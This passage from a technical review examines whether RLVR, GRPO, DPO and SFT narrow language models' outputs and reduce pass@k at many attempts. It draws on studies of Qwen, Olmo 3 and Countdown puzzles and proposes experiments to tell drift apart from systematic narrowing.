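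### Telling the explanations apart

The table compares the predictions for a problem on which A starts out twice as likely as B.

| Training | Published prediction | Prediction when sampling is modelled as above |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated fine-tuning on passing outputs | A takes over | The 2-to-1 ratio drifts at random |
| GRPO | The ratio drifts at random | A usually takes over |
| DPO | All correct texts become equally likely | A pulls ahead, further if β is small |

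Distinguishing drift from a systematic advantage takes repeated training runs, because A may take over in a single run either way. Under pure drift, a method's chance of being the only one left equals its initial share of the correct answers, so B should win about a third of the time. If A won ten runs out of ten, drift would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that result only 1.7% of the time. A developer can also stop training before either method disappears and average B's share over the runs. Under drift, that average stays at about a third while the individual runs spread apart, but a systematic advantage for A lowers it.

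For DPO, the most direct test is to train on two sets of pairs built from the same stored answers, one in the proportions in which the model sampled them and one with equal numbers of pairs for each method. If DPO equalises the methods' shares, B should gain with both sets. If the number of pairs determines the outcome, B should lose share with the first set and roughly hold it with the second, and a smaller $\beta$ should make B's eventual loss with the first set larger. The Phi runs of Cieślak and Łubiński, in which DPO left nearly all outputs identical, are already evidence against equalisation as a general rule, although a learned critic had ranked the answers for those pairs.

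Testing for interference requires a different comparison, using problems where B was the more common method before training. If the feedback from sampling works separately on each problem, B should extend its lead on these problems while A extends its lead on the others. If A also gains on these problems, learning on other problems must be affecting them, as apparently happened when the Qwen model stopped using code on Minerva.

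## Mathematics and code: does the model lose correct solutions?

Researchers agree that RLVR makes a model's first attempt more accurate. They disagree about how it affects the model's ability to solve problems that previously took dozens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that the model can no longer solve some of these problems after training, and that the untrained model could already solve everything the trained model can.

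### Better at one attempt, worse at many

The mathematics experiments compared Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with public versions of the same models trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. The training rewarded only correct answers. Both versions of each model got the same prompts, without worked examples, on six benchmarks. The largest $k$ was 1,024 on the two small competition sets, AMC23 and AIME 2024, and 128 on most of the others. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at $k=128$.

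They found the same pattern in code, where lucky guesses are much less of a worry. One comparison tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ before and after GRPO on 12,000 programming problems. Another compared DeepCoder-14B with its starting model on LiveCodeBench alone.

The specific problems each model solves are more informative than the averages. The table converts the percentages for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model into numbers of problems.

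| Benchmark and attempts | Solved by both | Only before RLVR | Only after RLVR | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 1,024 attempts | 19 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| MATH-500, 128 attempts | 462 | 18 | 5 | 15 |

In a range of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, both versions of the code model solved the same 19, the starting model alone solved another 4, and the trained model alone solved another 1. When Yue and colleagues gave the starting mathematics model 1,024 attempts at the five MATH-500 problems it had missed, it solved all five. For a fair comparison, the trained model would also need 1,024 attempts at the 18 it had missed.

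They also followed a single GRPO run on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, using 2,000 problems for training and 821 for testing. Results are given as percentages.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
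| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. In a comparison of six RLVR algorithms, which used the step-150 results for GRPO, three had a slightly higher pass@256 than the untrained model. So the loss depends heavily on the length of training, and a short run may show hardly any.

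Two obvious remedies did not close the gap with the untrained model at large $k$. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the untrained model's helped only slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because people add the penalty partly to protect variety. A model fine-tuned on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did beat its untrained version at every $k$, so higher accuracy doesn't have to come with a loss at many attempts.

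### Counting what training keeps and loses

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026) repeated the comparison with far more sampling, allowing up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some logic puzzles. It also covered science, factual questions and code. The table adds up the paper's counts over all domains, except in the last row, which covers mathematics only.

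| Model after RLVR | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

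Losses exceed gains in every row, but both are small compared with the number of problems the models could solve both before and after training. The 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1% of the problems they could solve before training, and the ProRL models lost 6 to 7%. The exception is OLMo-2, which started with the most unsolved mathematics problems and gained 83 of them, about a tenth of everything it could solve after training.

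Wu and colleagues describe these as counts of correct solutions, but they treat all outputs with the same verified answer as one. Their mathematics rows add up to 1,547, the number of problems in the six benchmarks. A problem therefore counts as kept if each model got it right at least once, even if the trained model has lost all but one of its methods for solving it. With thousands of attempts per problem, lucky guesses can again affect the results. On AIME 2024, the untrained model solved 28 of 30 problems in 8,192 attempts and the first ProRL model solved 25, but guessing blindly that many times would produce nearly all of the answers.

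### Training on problems that are already solved

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls. They deny that the fall shows a failure to learn anything new. Their argument starts from the eight outputs that RLVR typically samples per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is $1/8$, and at that rate

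$$\text{pass@}256 = 1-(7/8)^{256} \approx 1 - 1.4\times 10^{-15}.$$

The effect of a small further increase in the success rate $p$ is the derivative

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k\,(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

For $k=256$, this is 256 at $p=0$ and about $4\times10^{-13}$ at $p=1/8$. At $p=1/8$, further training on the problem can make the model more reliable at the first attempt, but it can add almost nothing to pass@256. It still shifts probability towards the solutions that the model samples most, both on this problem and, through the shared parameters, on others. Yuan and colleagues call this overtraining. According to them, most RLVR updates are of this kind from the first epoch (the first pass through the training problems).

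One success in eight doesn't prove that $p$ is near $1/8$. A problem with $p=0.01$ produces at least one success in eight 8% of the time, and its pass@256 is 92%. With $p=0.001$, this happens 0.8% of the time and pass@256 is only 23%. To account for this uncertainty, Yuan and colleagues treat every value of $p$ as equally likely beforehand, then average the derivative over the values that remain plausible after sampling. The average is 8.73 after no successes and 0.27 after one. That still puts 97% of the total weight on problems without a success, but on a training set full of nearly impossible problems, a single success would be much weaker evidence that $p$ is near $1/8$. The problems without a success also vary in $p$. One with $p=0.05$ is almost certain to be solved within 256 attempts, yet all eight samples fail 66% of the time.

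To test the argument, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs. Before training, the model averaged 26.5% pass@1 and 79.7% pass@256 on Minerva and OlympiadBench. By epoch 5, pass@1 had risen to 37.3% and pass@256 had fallen to 75.2%. By epoch 20, pass@1 had barely changed, at 37.7%, while pass@256 had fallen further to 70.6%. Stopping at epoch 5 would therefore have kept nearly all of the gain in pass@1 but avoided only about half of the fall in pass@256.

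They then looked for new abilities that the average might not show. On three benchmarks outside the training data, the untrained model failed all 256 attempts at 265 of the 976 problems. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of these 265 at least once. By epoch 20 it solved 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the untrained model had solved at least once.

Some of this movement is chance, and Yuan and colleagues provide a way to judge how much. Suppose a problem's success rate has not changed, and two sets of 256 attempts contain $c$ successes between them. The probability that all $c$ fall in the later set is

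$$\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c},$$

which is 50% for one success and 3% for five. Of the 38 gains at epoch 20, only 3 had five or more successes. Of the 152 losses, 32 had five or more before training. Across all the checkpoints, 11 of the 265 problems reached five successes at some point. The evidence for losses is therefore a good deal stronger than the evidence for gains.

Their other experiment is more persuasive. They trained separate models only on problems with exactly 0, 1, 4 or 8 successes in eight samples. In the run without successes every output earned a reward of −1, so training never reinforced a correct answer and only made the sampled wrong ones less likely. Pass@256 nevertheless rose above the untrained model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and by more as the number of successes went up. (Ordinary GRPO learns nothing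 from such problems.)

This is good evidence about which updates cause the damage, but weaker evidence that the model learnt anything new. A solution method that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can become easy to find without the model learning a new one. The experiments also used only one training set and one run per training method, with models of about 7 billion parameters.

Yuan and colleagues turned the averaged derivative into a weight on each problem, using $k=16$, and dropped problems with four or more successes in eight attempts. The resulting model equalled or beat the untrained one at pass@256 on all four benchmarks they tried. On OlympiadBench it scored 78.5%, the same as before training, compared with 68.7% for their plain RLVR run. Its pass@1 there was 37.1%, lower than GRPO's 39.6% but above the untrained model's 28.5%.

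### What expansion has needed

The title of *ProRL: Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), contradicts the view of Yue and colleagues. According to Wu and colleagues, the paper argues that the model without RLVR does better at large $k$ only in specialised fields where it was already well trained, and that RLVR can add a lot elsewhere.

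The recipe differed from ordinary RLVR in more than the length of training. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It used GRPO with a KL penalty, and periodically reset the reference model so that the penalty would not permanently hold the model near its starting point. It also used dynamic sampling and separate clipping limits for increases and decreases in probability.

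Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on *The Invisible Leash*, so the counts in the table above don't come from opponents of ProRL. The counts support ProRL on one point, since most of the problems the models gained were outside mathematics (31 of 36 for version 1 and 39 of 48 for version 2). Some puzzle types, such as colouring graphs with 20 vertices, showed clear gains. But version 1 also lost 107 problems outside mathematics and version 2 lost 113, so neither showed a net expansion on these tests.

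Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, report larger gains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics problems, then tested it on competition mathematics. On OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 rose from 16% to 23% after SFT on puzzles and to 29% after reinforcement learning. It reached 36% in a version with a novelty bonus, which rewards correct outputs to which a frozen copy of the SFT model assigns low probability.

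This too needed outside help, because the original model could hardly solve any of the puzzles, so nearly all of its outputs would have failed and given it little to learn from. Maniparambil and colleagues therefore started with SFT on verified solutions from a stronger DeepSeek model. They interpret the later gains as the model becoming able to solve more problems, but 32 attempts are too few to establish that. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 5%, pass@32 rises from 28% to 81%, even though the model could already solve the problem before training.

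They also classified the steps in the model's reasoning. After reinforcement learning without the bonus, tentative hypotheses on OlymMATH-Hard fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per solution, and explicit backtracking fell from 0.41 to 0.08. The model used a narrower range of reasoning steps, even though it solved more problems within 32 attempts. With the bonus, both kinds of step returned towards their earlier levels.

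### Counting every solution to a puzzle

None of these measurements shows whether a model loses correct solutions to a problem it still solves. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both $4\times7-9+5$ and $4\times9-7-5$ work. A program can list every valid solution, counting reorderings as the same solution. Zhou and Li sampled 320 outputs per puzzle and calculated coverage, the share of the puzzle's valid solutions that appeared at least once.

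They studied a public GRPO run and their own PPO run, both with 3-billion-parameter Qwen models. PPO is an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of with the rewards of the other outputs in a group. The table gives percentages.

| Run and step | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, untrained | 0.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 50.0 | 33.7 |
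| PPO, step 150 | 32.3 | 44.1 | 15.2 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 37.6 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 63.3 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 57.0 | 26.8 |

Coverage fell by 67% in the PPO run and by 43% in the GRPO run, but both declines are measured from an early checkpoint. Before training, the PPO model wrote fewer than 3% of its outputs in a valid format, and its coverage was slightly lower than at the end of training. The 67% is therefore the loss after the model had learnt the format.

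The clearest result comes from 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275. Coverage on these roughly halved, from 56.4% to 28.6%, but pass@64 did not show the loss and rose slightly, from 96.0% to 97.1%. Another 33 puzzles went from solved to unsolved and stayed unsolved in 2,048 attempts, but they are harder to interpret because the late model no longer gave a readable answer to any of them.

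### Finishing a route that the model no longer starts

A missing solution could mean that the model can no longer do the arithmetic, or only that it no longer starts that way. Zhou and Li distinguished these cases by supplying the first number and operator, such as "4 ×", and letting the model continue. At step 275, this raised the share of outputs that correctly completed the chosen opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. At step 50, the share with the opening supplied was 11.3%. The step-275 model was therefore better than the step-50 model at completing these solutions, although it used a smaller range of openings on its own.

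They also chose 28 openings that the model had used regularly at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When they supplied these openings, the step-275 model completed 52.9% correctly, about the same as the 47.5% at step 50. The model had stopped producing these openings but could still complete solutions that began with them. In the odd-number example, a model that has stopped using method B might still get 2500 if given the method's first line.

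This recovery is mainly limited to routes the model once used. In a separate pool of 800 puzzles, openings that the late model never used had an average completion rate of only 8.7%. Countdown is also a very short task, with only 6 to 10 tokens left after the opening. On GSM8K and MATH-500, Zhou and Li supplied first calculations that an untrained 7-billion-parameter model had used and its RLVR version had not. The RLVR version reached a correct answer 85.0% and 71.3% of the time, respectively, though in a long solution it may have returned to its usual method.

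The changes in probability during training fit this account. Zhou and Li scored the same correct solutions at an early and a late checkpoint, and found that the average log probability per token fell much more before the first operator than after it. The drops were 4.50 before and 0.28 after in the PPO run, and 8.08 and 0.71 in the GRPO run.

Simple attempts to increase variety had little effect. Prompting the late PPO model for a different method raised coverage from 11.1% to 12.5%, and a higher temperature raised it to 12.7%. Averaging the parameters of some of its later layers with those of the step-50 checkpoint raised coverage to 15.2% without lowering pass@1, which is a good reason to keep early checkpoints.

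Zhou and Li also ran SFT on solutions written by their solver. Increasing the number of solutions per training puzzle from one to four raised coverage from 47.1% to 70.9% and pass@1 from 12.0% to 33.3%. The GRPO model was more accurate than either SFT model, so comparing them with it is not a comparison at equal accuracy, but the SFT results show that the number of different correct solutions in the data matters a great deal. The variety was also easy to lose, as 500 further steps of GRPO from the four-solution model brought the entropy of its outputs close to zero.

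### Pipelines with a DPO stage

A solver can't list every solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, so Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation instead. They averaged it over six benchmarks, with 64 outputs per problem.

| Model, 7B | Pass@1, % | Pass@64, % | Entropy of first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 37.9 | 75.4 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5 after RLVR alone | 51.0 | 76.0 | 0.74 |
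| Olmo 3 after SFT | 44.7 | 78.1 | 1.19 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | 50.8 | 78.4 | 1.27 |
| Olmo 3 after RLVR | 61.3 | 82.8 | 1.14 |

The DPO stage raised accuracy by 6 points and increased entropy slightly. The RLVR stage then lowered entropy to just below the SFT level, a much smaller drop than in Qwen. On one GSM8K problem that every model solved, the untrained Qwen model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct solutions, while its RLVR version never did in 64 attempts. The Olmo models worked backwards 1, 8 and 6 times after SFT, DPO and RLVR, respectively.

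The two families differ in their data and starting points as well as their training stages, and the entropy in the table includes wrong solutions, so the comparison doesn't show that DPO protects variety. Zhou and Li also found that variety persisted without DPO when RLVR followed training on a stronger model's solutions, so a varied starting point may be what matters. The Olmo figures are also weak evidence about correctness pairs, since many of the Olmo 3 pairs simply contrast a large model's response with a small model's.

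### What carries over to preference pairs

Apart from the Olmo DPO stage and the SFT comparisons, all of this evidence concerns RLVR. For preference pairs, the overtraining argument implies that ordinary pair building with eight samples per prompt keeps only problems on which pass@256 is already close to 1, because each pair needs a passing output. It leaves out the problems that raised pass@256 in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Borrowed or corrected solutions would bring some of them back. Whether the remaining pairs narrow the model as RLVR does is a separate question, because a fixed set of pairs does not change as the model's sampling narrows.

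The closest evidence comes from two DPO experiments described earlier. Lanchantin and colleagues built pairs with an answer-matching checker and saw next-token entropy fall substantially when they kept refreshing the answers. Cieślak and Łubiński saw a Phi model collapse onto a single program, but a learned critic ranked their pairs. Neither experiment measured how many different correct solutions to the same problem the model could still produce after training.

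Countdown would allow that test, and none of the studies above ran it with pairs. A developer could start from a model that already writes valid answers, sample 16 outputs per puzzle, and check them with the solver. They would then train one copy of the model with DPO on fixed pairs, another with DPO on refreshed pairs, and a third with GRPO, repeating each run over several random seeds. They would compare checkpoints with equal pass@1 and count solutions only on puzzles that all three models still solve. If coverage fell in the other two models but not in the one trained on fixed pairs, repeated sampling would be the likely cause. If it fell in all three, the developer could train a fourth model on fixed pairs, with equal numbers for each opening, to test whether a better choice of pairs can prevent the loss.

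## Which training stage narrows outputs, and on which tasks

If a model's outputs are narrower after SFT, DPO and RLVR, any of the three stages or the data could be responsible. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate these causes using Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints after every stage. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks with 13 models, each with 7 billion parameters, and mainly measured the average distance between the outputs' embeddings.

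### Three routes from one base model

One of the 13 models is the base model, which has had no post-training. The others come from three routes:

- The reasoning route uses SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs and then RLVR follow.
- The instruction route starts from the reasoning route's SFT checkpoint. It adds a second SFT stage, on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources and without written reasoning, followed by DPO on about 260,000 pairs and RLVR.
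- The RLVR-only route applies RLVR directly to the base model. It has six models, with rewards for mathematics, code, format constraints or general tasks.

The table gives the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruction | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
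| RLVR only | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The −38 compares the instruction route's SFT checkpoint with the base model, not with the checkpoint where that route began. That starting checkpoint had only 38% of the base model's variety left, and the SFT stage raised this to 62%. The same training method reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the second dataset's wider range of sources, though they note that retraining any collapsed model might have a similar effect.

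DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining variety on the reasoning route and more than a third on the instruction route. DPO can therefore narrow a model considerably, but most of the Olmo 3 pairs contrast a strong model with a weak one, so these figures are only indirect evidence about pairs built from correctness checks.

The averages also obscure clear narrowing by RLVR on GSM8K. The instruction route's DPO stage raised the distance between correct answers from 0.098 to 0.137, and RLVR then cut it to 0.074. Accuracy rose only from 77% to 80% during RLVR, so removing errors can't explain the drop in distance.

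The 93% for RLVR alone is less impressive because most of these models had learnt little. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% at the end of the instruction route and 93% at the end of the reasoning route. One code model with longer training did improve a lot, from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval. Its correct programs were closer together in embedding distance than the base model's (0.071 against 0.123), but they differed in structure almost as much (0.576 against 0.590).

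Karouzos and colleagues also switched off the written reasoning in the reasoning models, to check whether that format was limiting the answers. On GSM8K the distance stayed at about 0.05, and accuracy fell by 18 points. On TL;DR, a set of forum posts to summarise, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Part of that recovered variety may just be poor writing, because the summaries beat the reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights and that no task recovered, although their own TL;DR figures are an exception to the second claim.

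The three routes differ in data and starting points as well as stages, and there is only one model per checkpoint, so the study can show where variety fell in Olmo 3 but not how much SFT, DPO or RLVR reduces it in general.

### How much of the loss is lost error

Defenders of post-training can argue that some of this variety was lost only because the model gives fewer wrong answers. The table compares the base model with the final model of the instruction route on the six tasks with checkable answers. The last column divides the fall in variety among correct outputs by the fall among all outputs.

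| Task | All outputs | Correct outputs only | Ratio of the falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

This ratio is only a rough guide. Karouzos and colleagues call it the share of genuine narrowing and put it at 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. Their MBPP figure seems inconsistent with the distances they report, which give 62% here and 65% for the reasoning route.

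The two extremes, HumanEval and IFEval, make sense. Nearly all of the base model's HumanEval programs failed, so most of their variety was among failed programs. IFEval checks only format, so two passing responses can differ as much as two failing ones. Most of the variety lost on IFEval was among passing responses.

On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers already varied little. Their Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different outputs, was 1.7. It fell to 1.3 on the reasoning route and 1.5 on the instruction route. The score is based on embeddings, which can miss differences in method.

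### Stories and contested questions

Concern about variety in open-ended writing is older than RLVR. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model trained on people's judgements. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Kirk's team found that this training reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. Narrowing can therefore happen without a correctness check. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared responses to open-ended requests within and between models, and found very similar outputs across many model families and sizes. If different models resemble one another, sampling from several of them adds less variety than one would expect from their number.

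In Olmo 3, stories became much less varied after training, with the Vendi score for 16 stories falling from 6.9 to 2.6 on both the reasoning and instruction routes. A model judge preferred the later stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, so the individual stories were apparently much better. But the judge compared stories in pairs, so it could not penalise a model for writing nearly the same story 16 times. The RLVR-only models kept nearly all of their variety and won about half of their comparisons, as one would expect if training had not changed their stories.

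On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested and value-laden topics, both routes removed 78% of the base model's variety. The reasoning model's outputs still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, but the instruction model's no longer did. Neither result shows which opinions disappeared. A model could drop a minority view and still phrase the remaining ones in many ways.

Narrowing also coincided with a loss of correct answers on TruthfulQA, whose questions can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions. The base model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 28.5% of the questions. This fell to 19.3% on the reasoning route and 19.6% on the instruction route. Single-attempt accuracy also fell, from 10.0% to 8.6% and 8.1% respectively. The loss of wrong answers can't fully explain the narrowing, because the later models were wrong more often.

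### Rewards for format, mathematics and code

Karouzos and colleagues also compared the RLVR-only models by type of reward. The model trained on format constraints kept 99% of the base model's variety and the one trained on code kept 88%, with mathematics in between. They suggest that a pass-or-fail reward based on running the model's code narrows the model more than broader rewards do.

The ranking depends heavily on one task. On CRUXEval, where the model has to predict the output of a given program, the format model's variety doubled. Without that task, the average variety kept is 95% for mathematics, 93% for format and 89% for code. The model with general rewards kept only 87%, which goes against the idea that broader rewards preserve more. A second code model, trained for more steps, kept more variety than the first on all eight tasks outside reasoning and code. With so few models per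 reward, the type of reward may matter much less than other details of the training.

### Fine-tuning as the source

The reasoning route lost most of its variety at SFT, and other researchers had already found narrowing there. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B for up to ten epochs on 30,000 reworded problems from GSM8K or MATH. Single-attempt accuracy kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early. For Gemma on GSM8K, they sampled 100 solutions per test problem and found that the final answers, embeddings and sequences of arithmetic operations all became more alike. The sequences are especially useful evidence because they don't change when a model merely rewords the same calculation.

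The gains were uneven because SFT made the model nearly certain to solve some problems and nearly certain to fail others. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not restore the lost variety. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a workshop paper by the same group, reports that self-improvement did not restore pass@k either.

The effect was weaker in a larger model with broader data. When Dang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 114,000 varied questions with DeepSeek-R1's answers, pass@16 and pass@32 never fell, though they improved more slowly than pass@1. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes the broader claim. It compared RL-trained models with their baselines and found that pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1. This is good evidence against a general collapse within ten attempts, but it does not test the losses that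 Yue and colleagues saw at tens or hundreds of attempts, or the effect of repeating SFT many times on a narrow dataset.

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) studied how the amount of SFT affects later RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with solutions by Gemini 2.5 Flash, stopping after between 1 and 5.8 epochs. They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

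| Measurement | 1 epoch of SFT | 5.8 epochs of SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 before GRPO | 0.151 | 0.187 |
| Pass@10 before GRPO, 128 samples per problem | 0.663 | 0.700 |
| Best pass@10 during GRPO, 20 samples per problem | 0.806 | 0.481 |
| Pass@10 after GRPO, 128 samples per problem | 0.597 | 0.553 |

The checkpoint with more SFT looked better before GRPO and did worse afterwards, though how much worse is very uncertain. The gap is 0.325 in the best scores during training, which come from 40 problems, but 0.044 in the more thorough test at the end. A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, showed no such reversal, and its pass@10 rose slightly after GRPO at every amount of SFT tested.

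Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to how many groups the model can learn from. In one run, the most heavily fine-tuned Qwen model fell to a pass rate of 2% during GRPO. At that rate, 85% of groups of eight outputs contain only failures, and the model learns nothing from them. DeepSeek-Coder started at 35% or higher, so most of its groups contained both passing and failing outputs. A shortage of such mixed groups would also reduce the number of preference pairs.

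They also tried to repair the heavily fine-tuned Qwen model with label smoothing, which moves a little probability to every token in the vocabulary. This raised pass@1 before GRPO to 0.600, but the best pass@10 during GRPO was only 0.214. The result comes from a single run, but it suggests that flattening the token probabilities doesn't bring back alternative solutions.

All these SFT datasets contained solutions written by other models or derived from an existing dataset. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026, *What pass@k Cannot Measure*) instead fine-tuned a model on its own passing outputs and compared this with GRPO. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 1,500 GSM8K problems that it solved in one to seven of eight attempts. For fine-tuning, they kept only the shortest passing solution to each problem. After 187 steps, the number of different final answers in 32 samples had risen by 0.56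 per problem with fine-tuning and fallen by 1.30 with GRPO. The direction of change was consistent across each method's three runs.

Each GSM8K problem has one correct answer, so any other answer is a mistake. GRPO reached 63.4% accuracy and fine-tuning reached 57.1%, slightly below the starting model. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers per problem, the variety of those answers differed by less than 3%. Most of the original gap in variety therefore came from GRPO making fewer mistakes, as defenders of post-training would expect.

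Even among correct solutions, the GRPO model's contained 15% fewer distinct three-word sequences than the fine-tuned model's, and 14% fewer when all solutions were cut to the same length. Without the same figure for the starting model, we can't tell how much of this difference came from GRPO narrowing outputs and how much from fine-tuning widening them. The result still fits poorly with Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's prediction that fine-tuning on passing outputs concentrates a model more than GRPO does, though 187 steps may be too few for a fair test.

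These experiments point to SFT as a likely cause of narrowing when the training data is uniform or repeated many times. They give much less reason to expect narrowing from a short SFT stage on varied solutions.

### Training on one skill and testing on others

Training a model on one kind of checked problem may make it better or worse at tasks the checker never scored. The RLVR-only Olmo models are convenient for testing this because they all started from the same base model and most trained on a single type of reward. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in the last column, which shows how often a model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's on Alpaca, a set of general requests.

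| Reward | GSM8K | IFEval | MBPP | CRUXEval | Wins on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.0 | 44.7 | 23.9 | 16.4 | – |
| Mathematics | 61.0 | 47.7 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 53.1 |
| Code | 58.2 | 47.0 | 24.8 | 10.0 | 55.4 |
| Format constraints | 49.8 | 59.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 32.8 |
| General tasks | 61.0 | 46.6 | 24.9 | 18.8 | 76.7 |

Training on format constraints raised the IFEval score by 15 points, but the judge preferred the resulting model's general answers only a third of the time. This fits the loss of answer quality that Pyatkin and colleagues saw with the same kind of reward. The apparent loss of about 6 points on GSM8K is less certain, because another of the study's tables lists the base model at 52% instead of 56%, which would shrink the loss to about 2 points.

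Code training seems to have made the code model worse at a closely related skill, predicting a program's output. The share of CRUXEval problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 61.0% to 52.2%. The RLVR stage of the instruction route similarly raised HumanEval accuracy from 73.3% to 81.2% but lowered CRUXEval accuracy from 32.9% to 18.0%. Some of these failures may be due to answer format. The final reasoning model scored 15.8% on CRUXEval with its reasoning and 27.7% without it, which would be odd if it couldn't work out what the programs do.

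Variety on untrained tasks can fall too. On the general requests, the average distance between outputs dropped from 0.319 to between 0.155 and 0.178 in the models trained on code, format constraints and general tasks. The Vendi score fell only slightly, from 2.2 to 2.0 or 2.1. A likely reason is that the base model sometimes wrote a different kind of output, such as an empty or broken one, and training made this rarer. The two models with longer training, one on mathematics and one on code, showed almost no drop.

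Rath and colleagues trained only on GSM8K, tested on MATH-500, and found that the effect depended on problem difficulty. On the two easiest levels, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.6 to 3.3 points, while fine-tuning on the model's own solutions lowered it by 1.4 to 3.7 points. On the two hardest levels, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 3 to 3.5 points at one, two and four attempts. GRPO scored 0.7 points below the starting model at one attempt and 3.7 points below at 16, but neither difference was statistically significant. GRPO beat fine-tuning on these hard problems at one attempt only because its accuracy fell less, so comparing the two trained models without the starting model would have made this look like a gain.

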